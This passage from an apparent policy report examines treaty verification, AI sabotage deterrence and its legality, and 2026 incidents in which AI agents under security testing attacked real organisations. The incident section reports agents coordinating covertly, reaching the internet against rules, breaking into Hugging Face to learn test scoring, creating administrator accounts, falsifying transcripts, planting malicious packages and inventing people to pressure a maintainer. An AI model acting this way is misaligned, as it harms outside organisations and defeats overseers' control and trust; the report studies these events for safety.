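| *International AI Safety Report*, low end | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 2.5 times | 5.0 years |
| RAND | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 years |

These gains could undermine Plan A's estimate of a decade. A covert project whose algorithms improved sixfold a year would make up for a 30-fold shortage of chips in just under two years. It could then work as fast as a leading laboratory did before the deal, and might finish about a year later, for a total of about three years instead of 11. The 11-year estimate holds only if the deal greatly slows improvement in the algorithms that the project can use.

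#### Could a treaty slow the gains?

Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a treaty that stopped the leading laboratories from growing or moved researchers to other work. Recent gains came while these laboratories were growing very quickly. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew by about 2.3 times a year, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability*.

A hidden project may benefit less than a large laboratory from any further algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithms improved far more for large training runs than for tiny ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold. But a hidden project with even 10,000 chips would work at a scale where the gains have been much larger, since a single H100 can perform 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in about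 ten seconds.

The same research suggests that progress comes in jumps. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gains (in logarithmic terms) came from one change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. A treaty might therefore seem to work for years, until someone found a new design that sharply reduced the number of chips needed. Tightening the rules a little each year would not prepare inspectors for this.

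AI may still become far more efficient. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. If researchers ever matched the brain's efficiency, 500,000 hidden chips could run the equivalent of 500,000 people.

### Leaked algorithms

Plan A treats chips and algorithms differently because chips are much easier to control. A covert project can copy an algorithmic idea from a published paper or a stolen file, which it can't do with a chip. RAND counts new algorithmic methods among the most valuable assets in AI, which makes them an obvious target for spies. The two governments in the scenario therefore try to get most of their progress from larger training runs on monitored chips, and regulators limit improvements in algorithms.

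Plan A also requires companies to publish their research. This lets outsiders check how developers train AI, and it makes secret discoveries less profitable. Critics consider the requirement a serious weakness because a covert project could read everything the open laboratories had learned. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted governments to restrict publication, as the United States did with radar and nuclear research.

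A defender of Plan A replied that secrecy would not solve the problem between the United States and China. If their officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would know about a dangerous algorithm even if the public did not, and either could run it secretly. The reply is convincing for those two governments, but secrecy could still keep the algorithm from criminals, companies and smaller states, at least for a time.

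Another critic doubted that regulators could tell a harmless improvement from a dangerous one. A company might publish a method for making its AI more pleasant to use that also made it slightly more capable. By the time officials had agreed on what it did, other companies would have copied it. The critic thought regulation could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. In the sixfold case, the hundredfold gain would then take about 5.1 years instead of 2.6, still much less than the decade Plan A needs. One of the plan's supporters has accepted that publication alone would not slow progress enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

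### Idle compute if the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, worries that Plan A would make its own collapse more dangerous, because companies would keep adding chips while the deal held back their software. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares this unused potential to dry wood that a spark could ignite.

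Davidson notes that total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He applies the AI Futures Project's own rule that each tenfold increase makes the final stage of AI progress about five times as fast. If that stage would have taken a year without the deal, the deal's collapse in 2033 would shorten it to about two weeks (5<sup>2</sup> = 25 times faster), and a collapse in 2040 would shorten it to less than a day (5<sup>4</sup> = 625 times faster). The rule may not hold over such a large range, because some research steps take time however many chips are available. But even if Davidson's speedup for 2033 is five times too high, governments would have only about ten weeks to respond.

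Governments could reduce this danger by allowing fewer legal chips. Some of Plan A's critics prefer that approach because chips are physical objects that officials can count, and one thought it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project considers strict chip limits a serious alternative but points out that a hidden cluster would matter more in a world with little legal compute. A covert project with 100,000 chips might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 over a decade and gain an advantage that nobody else could match. Legal chips would protect other countries from such a project, but they could also set off a much faster race if the deal failed.

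Plan A also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", according to Mowshowitz's round-up. Each government could destroy the other's data centres, so neither could expect to leave the deal and use its idle chips undisturbed.

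## Threats of sabotage between AI powers

Plan A would use the threat of attacks on data centres to back up an agreement between two governments. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a strategy that three American writers proposed in March 2025, could work without any agreement. Each major power would be ready to disable its rivals' most dangerous AI projects, to deter them from seeking dominance through AI. No world authority would have to approve an attack. Past attacks on nuclear programmes sometimes delayed them by years, but one probably led the target country to pursue a larger, secret programme. International law also forbids the more violent attacks that MAIM threatens, at least in most circumstances.

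### How MAIM would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival might use it to develop weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works differently. A state would attack before its rival succeeded, so the strategy does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible.

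The attacks would become more severe if milder ones failed:

1. Spies and hackers find out how far the rival has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the chips, so that training goes wrong for no obvious reason.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

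Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat is credible because a leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies also have weak security.

To keep the arrangement stable, rivals would tell each other which activities they would treat as a threat and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. They would also avoid suddenly fortifying their own projects, because others could think they were preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to supplement spying over time. They think deterrence could lead to a treaty, because wary governments will not accept a halt unless they can detect and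 stop violations.

### Seeing the project in time

A government cannot act on a threat to stop a project it hasn't noticed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress. They can watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leave no visible trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors.

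Arnold adds that work on superintelligence may be spread across many laboratories and may advance faster than spies can report. Spying is also dangerous, because a state that checks on a rival by stealing its plans can use them to catch up.

These difficulties can produce both errors that occurred in Iraq. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or American agencies might overlook a new model design until China had used it. Fear of missing a real threat makes a mistaken attack more likely. If a government attacked whenever it saw a 10% chance of real danger, the threshold in the Iraq example, nine in ten of its attacks could hit harmless projects. A rival that knew of this threshold would also have a reason to strike first.

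Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but they also present MAIM as a way to make the race safer, and it can do that only if the inspections and warnings they recommend come before a crisis.

### Agreeing on a trigger

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest acting against an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this red line comes too late, because a recursion might reach superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. The views in the essay are his own, not MIRI's. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence.

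The line that would trigger an attack is also unclear. AI systems already do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and a company could hand over a little more each month without any single step justifying an attack. Even developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge both the automation of research and the capabilities of the models from outside the company.

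Abecassis argues that the proposed remedy is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs those inspections to detect the violations it threatens to punish, so its threat is not credible without them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state threatening sabotage does not need to define exactly what would trigger it. American generals, for example, have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently destructive", and no rival has tested the limit. An early, mild act of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far.

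Ambiguous threats probably deter attacks on power grids better than they deter AI research. Everyone would know if a cyberattack had blacked out a country, but two governments could sincerely disagree about whether recursive AI self-improvement had begun. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both, but enforcing such a line would also stop a lot of useful AI.

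### What earlier attacks achieved

Three attacks on nuclear programmes show how much time sabotage can gain, and what else it can cause.

| Attack | Immediate result | Delay | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Reactor destroyed | Permanent for that reactor, disputed for the bomb | Larger, secret enrichment programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | No known attempt to rebuild | Syria cleared the site before inspectors came |
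| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges broken | Estimates from almost none to two years | Worm spread worldwide, and Iran expanded its cyber forces |

#### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Israel said Iraq had meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs.

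However, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on new Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that the raid also set off a new, secret weapons programme. Until then, Iraqi scientists had been exploring their options without a firm order or much money. After the raid they turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor but easier to hide. Inspectors missed this programme until 1991, when Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

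Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said in 2003 that the effort had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Some of his other claims about Iraq's weapons turned out to be false, so these figures may be unreliable, but other evidence also points to a large expansion.

Supporters of the raid reply that Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb. Recordings that American forces captured in Iraq include discussions from before 1981 of how nuclear weapons would help in a war with Israel. If Osirak had produced plutonium, Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The raid probably closed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed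 ended the programme.

#### The Syrian reactor

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, apparently with North Korean help. Israeli agents obtained photographs of the inside in March 2007. American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor, and Israel bombed it on September 6.

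The builders of the Syrian reactor kept it secret for about six years. Israel then took six months to decide and act, but still destroyed the reactor before it was running. Israel said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors found traces of uranium at the site in June 2008, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

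Israel's strike on Syria's reactor is the best example in favor of preventive attack. It may also be the example least like AI, since Syria had one reactor, depended on foreign help to build it and was much weaker than Israel.

#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially confirmed this. The worm probably broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, or 11%, and Abecassis gives the same share.

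American officials told reporters that the Stuxnet worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Some independent analysts saw hardly any delay, because Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and its output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Stuxnet also escaped from the Natanz enrichment plant and infected about 100,000 computers worldwide, where it did little direct damage. Security researchers took it apart and published how it worked. Iran then invested heavily in its own hackers, whom American officials blamed for attacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

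### How long sabotage would delay an AI project

Losing 11% of its chips would barely slow an AI project. If its speed depended only on the number of chips, 12 months of work would take about 13.5 months:

12 / 0.89 ≈ 13.5

Tampering with the training process might also fail. Abecassis notes that developers constantly measure a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice the problem and return to an earlier saved copy. A worm that damaged hardware would have to work on different kinds of chips at sites with different operators, who could switch off the power once they saw it spreading. Bombs can destroy a building and its contents, but the attacker would have to hit enough of the rival's sites. A strike after training had finished might also miss copies of the model elsewhere.

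Repeated attacks could add up to a long delay. Suppose a project needs 12 months of uninterrupted work, and a saboteur strikes every four months and undoes three months of progress each time. The project gains only one month per cycle until it is close enough to finish between attacks, so it takes about three years. If each attack undid four months of progress, the project would never finish. In war games about superintelligence, Abecassis observed continual sabotage that slowed both countries' projects without halting them, though the sample was small.

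Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about what attackers could achieve, and say a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the United States might not trust American models for military use if China planted hidden malicious code in them, or merely claimed to have done so. Still, neither these attacks nor the historical ones suggest that a single act of sabotage would end a determined great power's project. The delay could help diplomacy if governments used the time to negotiate.

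### Deterrence and the risk of war

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it unlikely to succeed. If sabotage only causes delay, a state may need deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. For MAIM, that would mean attacks on other targets and a greater risk of war.

Denial also gives a rival little reason to stop voluntarily. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. Continuing through several warnings would also reveal the state's intentions.

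Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions with Oscar Delaney whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Delaney later split the argument into three steps and gave each a rough probability, assuming that the United States was ahead:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
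- If so, China attacks American projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
- If China does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney therefore puts the chance that MAIM works as described at about 25%. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This need not mean nuclear war, but it is a high risk for a strategy meant to bring stability. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and the steps influence one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

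American strategists have discussed similar attacks on China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises American policymakers to use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might try to keep China from building AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. According to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, proposed considering military strikes on Chinese data centres as well as cyberattacks. The arms analyst William Hartung called the plans reckless, and Chinese state media compared them to terrorism. CNAS says that building such AI would not automatically make a country dominant, which weakens the case for risking a war to stop China from building it.

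#### Protecting data centres

A government that wanted MAIM to work would have to leave its own data centres open to attack. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that would follow, because it would let rivals watch a project and disable it without bombs. Weaker security would also let criminals and other states steal the models.

Other strategists propose making AI systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on Cold War measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry and seeks to deter conflict through resilience. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state would have less reason to strike first if the attack were likely to fail. However, resilience would also make a treaty banning superintelligence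 harder to enforce, because a site that can survive an attack is harder to shut down if its owner breaks the law.

### The law on attacking an AI project

The United Nations Charter prohibits threatening or using force against another state. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is illegal when using it would be illegal. MAIM's legality therefore depends largely on whether the threatened attacks would be lawful. The same is true of the threats behind what MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint".

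Espionage, the first step, is not generally illegal under international law, although it breaks the target's national laws. A cyberattack counts as force if it does damage comparable to a physical attack. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential study of cyber warfare, classes Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts on whether it was serious enough to be an "armed attack". Bombing a data centre would clearly be a use of force.

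The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force if no permanent member vetoes it. A state may also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

Many governments accept that a state can act in self-defence shortly before an attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual* is looser, allowing a state to act at its last real opportunity to defend itself if the other side is clearly committed to attacking.

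This looser test resembles the detection-and-response window, but it still requires a coming attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Under present law, however, building a powerful weapon is not an attack. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the only limits on a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. The self-defence argument would be stronger if there were good evidence that a government planned to use its superintelligence to disarm others, and weaker if the main danger was an accident, because then nobody would be planning an attack.

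Israel made a similar argument to the Security Council after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, saying it had acted in self-defence. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter but imposed no sanctions. Few governments protested after Israel's later raid on Syria, so an attacker may break the law and face few consequences. China or the United States, however, could retaliate against an attacker without help from the Council.

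An attacker would also have to obey the laws of war, which allow attacks only on military targets. A data centre that trained military AI might qualify, but one that mainly served hospitals and banks normally would not. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Bombing an American company's data centre abroad would also be an attack on the host country.

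### Could a treaty give consent in advance?

A treaty against building superintelligence would give states more legal options for responding to a country that builds it, even if the treaty did not mention force. States injured by a breach could take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, meant to make the violator comply. Countermeasures cannot lawfully involve force, but they could include suspending trade agreements or perhaps disrupting a computer network without physical damage. Without a treaty, building superintelligence would usually break no international rule, so other states would have no legal basis for countermeasures.

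States can also consent to foreign military action on their own territory, as many do when they invite allied troops. MIRI's draft would extend this by having members agree in advance to "protective actions" against violators. The legal principle *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept", would seem to bind them to that consent. Future of Citizenship's *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (October 2026) examines how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

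Lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. One side can argue that the Charter protects states from force they have not accepted, so a state that signed a clear clause has no grounds to object. The other can reply that a government resisting an attack is not consenting to it. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, and many lawyers regard its ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can set aside.

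Cyprus accepted such a clause in a 1960 treaty, which let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take "action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek government. Cyprus denied that "action" included force, and Turkish troops have stayed in the north of the island ever since.

The African Union's founding treaty explicitly allows the union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the union's security council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, where political killings had raised fears of mass atrocities. Burundi's government said it would treat them as invaders. The following month African leaders decided not to send the force without Burundi's consent, although the country had accepted the treaty years before.

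An AI treaty could reduce doubt about whether sabotage is legal by precisely defining the violations that permit it, limiting it to chips and data centres, and requiring an independent panel to confirm the evidence first. If breakout could take only weeks, the panel would need a deadline of days. These terms would bind only members, so sabotage against a country that had never joined would still require a Security Council vote or a valid claim of self-defence.

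## Stopping a rogue AI system: the incidents of 2026

Inspections, sanctions and sabotage can stop a dangerous AI project only if people can still shut down the system it has built. In 2026 AI systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during security tests, although nobody had told them to attack real targets. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether people could stop a rogue AI system, meaning one that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Once operators decided to act, they could shut the systems down, in one case within an hour. But they discovered some break-ins only months later, and all the systems were running on computers their operators controlled.

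### The case for early containment

The first rogue AI system might be only slightly more capable than today's models. It would make mistakes and need expensive chips, so people could catch it and tighten the rules before a stronger one appeared. This hopeful argument depends on four premises:

- Dangerous abilities arrive gradually, so a system that can do some harm appears well before one that nobody can stop.
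- A weak system leaves traces that people or their software notice.
- Responders act faster than the system gains abilities, money or computers.
- Responders can find every copy and shut it down.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

A misaligned system, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might also have a reason to act early. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that such a system could not safely build a stronger successor until it knew how to make the successor share its goals. If that proved too hard, the system might flee while still fairly weak. But a system that expected its developers to give it more access later would have a reason to wait.

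### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on isolated computers with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to contact one another and reach the internet.

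Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that an automated grader would disqualify them for cheating.

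OpenAI had several earlier warnings. An agent left its first note for other agents on an internal server on May 12, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board the agents had improvised, and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the message board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' activity made the server fail on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

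The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, a Saturday, and stayed for about two and a half days, until the company cut off their access (Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). AI software that sorts security alerts revealed the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Its defences may not be the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents' test runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine.

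OpenAI took longer, detecting the new activity on July 19, 11 days after the agents had returned to the internet and 22 days after its staff had let the earlier test continue. After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on July 25 and shut down one last related version on July 29.

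#### A week to identify the attacker

When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI learned only after this announcement that its agents were involved (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared their evidence. Identifying the source therefore took until a week after the attack ended, even though both companies were willing to share what they knew.

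RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that tested how American officials might handle a much larger attack. Players had to advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's fuller account, they did not learn that uncontrolled agents were responsible until about a week of game time had passed. This delay matches the week at Hugging Face, but the exercise's designers chose it, so it is not evidence of how long a real investigation would take. In a crisis between the United States and China, a week of uncertainty could be long enough for one government to blame the other.

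### Break-ins that went unnoticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). In August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

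Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to real networks. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours and ended without anyone noticing the break-in. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

Outside defences limited one of the attacks. The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, whose automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

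Another model stopped its attack by itself after it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident that July. It had deliberately given the models internet access to measure what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

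AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on the fourth day. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases it narrowly avoided harm and relied on human vigilance to do so.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and when | Containment | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | July 13 | AI-assisted monitoring |
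| OpenAI agents on OpenAI's network | May 12, and again on July 8 | OpenAI, in late May, on June 27, July 5 and July 19 | Partial on July 5 and 6, then July 19 to 29 | Control of the computers and models |
| Anthropic's four incidents | From January | Anthropic, July and August | None needed, because the runs had ended | Time limits or other ends to the tests |
| AISI's tests | July 25 | AISI, July 28 | Within an hour of the alert | Traffic monitoring and control of the computers |

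These cases support the premise that weak systems leave traces, but a trace is useful only if someone looks at it in time. Anthropic had the evidence of its first incident for about seven months before anyone found it. The cases also cannot show how many similar break-ins have gone undetected.

### Why the operators could shut them down

In every case, responders wanted to stop the model, and it was running on computers that its developer or tester controlled, so they could end the test and restrict access to the model's files. The leaders of an unlawful project might instead hide a loss of control from inspectors, or try to regain control without admitting that the project existed. If a copy escaped, responders would have to find it on other people's computers, perhaps in countries that refused to help.

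Investigators also had unusually good records, because they could read the agents' step-by-step reasoning, in which the agents often discussed their plans openly. Even so, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. People investigating an escaped system from outside might have no transcripts.

The agents were not trying to survive. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found that Claude had neither copied itself elsewhere nor tried to hide what it had done. Dubach also warns against estimating how often such attacks will happen from one unusual test with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the test with the normal ChatGPT safeguards and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. This is reassuring for ordinary products, but the builders of an illegal system might not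 use such safeguards.

Shutting down an agent also does not remove what it has left behind. On July 19, a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that another agent had left online. Responders therefore have to remove what an agent leaves behind as well as stop it, or another agent may use it.

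#### If a copy escapes

Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying a large model's files (about a terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) would take a little over two hours:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds

AISI's one-hour response would be fast enough if the alert came when the copying began, but OpenAI's 11 days would be much too slow. Developers can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold their models. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch the copying to about nine days, if the system could not bypass it.

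After an escape, responders would have to shut down copies faster than the system made new ones. If the number of copies grows by a fraction *g* each day and responders then remove a fraction *d*, the total shrinks only if

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) < 1

In an invented example, ten copies of a rogue AI system are running, their number grows by 10% a day, and responders remove 15% a day. The responders would be down to one copy in about five weeks. If they started 60 days late, they would face about 3,000 copies and need about four months to get down to one. If the number of copies grew by 20% a day, removing 15% a day would not reduce it.

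Growth would be difficult for an early system, because each copy of a large model needs a server with several advanced chips. The system would have to steal or buy access to such servers, and cloud companies could notice and cut it off. Growth would become easier if smaller or more efficient models could do the same work.

### How capable the systems were

In February and March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, METR studied whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a minimal one but could not make it very hard to shut down, according to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", as quoted in Daily AI Bites' *METR Study*.

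In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the claim comes from a 186-page report that also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

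METR's judgement supports the hopeful argument for the models of mid-2026 but gives little reason to expect the same of later ones. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, more capable models will be less safe unless safeguards improve at least as fast as those abilities.

### Last resorts against a system that has spread

If a rogue AI system had already spread around the world, turning off one company's computers would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study by Vermeer (2025), examined three drastic responses that a government could, in principle, carry out quickly and without other countries' agreement. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none was reliable and that all three faced major practical obstacles and could do catastrophic damage.

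The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,300 kilometres away. But one explosion would affect only part of the world, and shielded computers might survive. Hospitals and water systems would lose power, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack.

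A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the system to spread or coordinate its copies. Governments can do this nationally. In January 2011, Egypt cut off most of its internet within hours by ordering a few providers to disconnect, and kept it off for about five days. But the global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so no single authority could order them all to shut down. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, deliveries and the responders' own communications. Copies of the system could keep running offline and reconnect later.

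Governments could also release a specialised AI, which 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* calls a "hunter-killer", to find and disable the rogue system. This could do less physical damage than the other options, but governments would have to build and test the AI before the crisis, and it might itself get out of control. In 2003, for example, someone released a much simpler program, a computer worm called Welchia, that removed another worm, Blaster, and repaired the weakness Blaster had used. Welchia produced so much traffic that it overloaded many networks.

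Vermeer concluded that people are not prepared for a malicious AI system spread across the world. The ordinary measures that worked in July 2026, such as isolating servers and replacing stolen credentials, would do far less harm, but they work only if responders catch the system while it has few copies. A treaty's register of AI chips could help responders decide where to look, although it might leave out clusters large enough to run a copy.

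### Objections to the hopeful argument

#### Sudden jumps in ability

A new training method could produce a system too capable to stop the first time it goes wrong. Abilities can also jump when many agents work together. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the message board within hours of its first message, and about 700 were attacking Hugging Face less than three days later. METR found that together they achieved things none could have done alone. Testing a single agent would therefore have underestimated the group's abilities.

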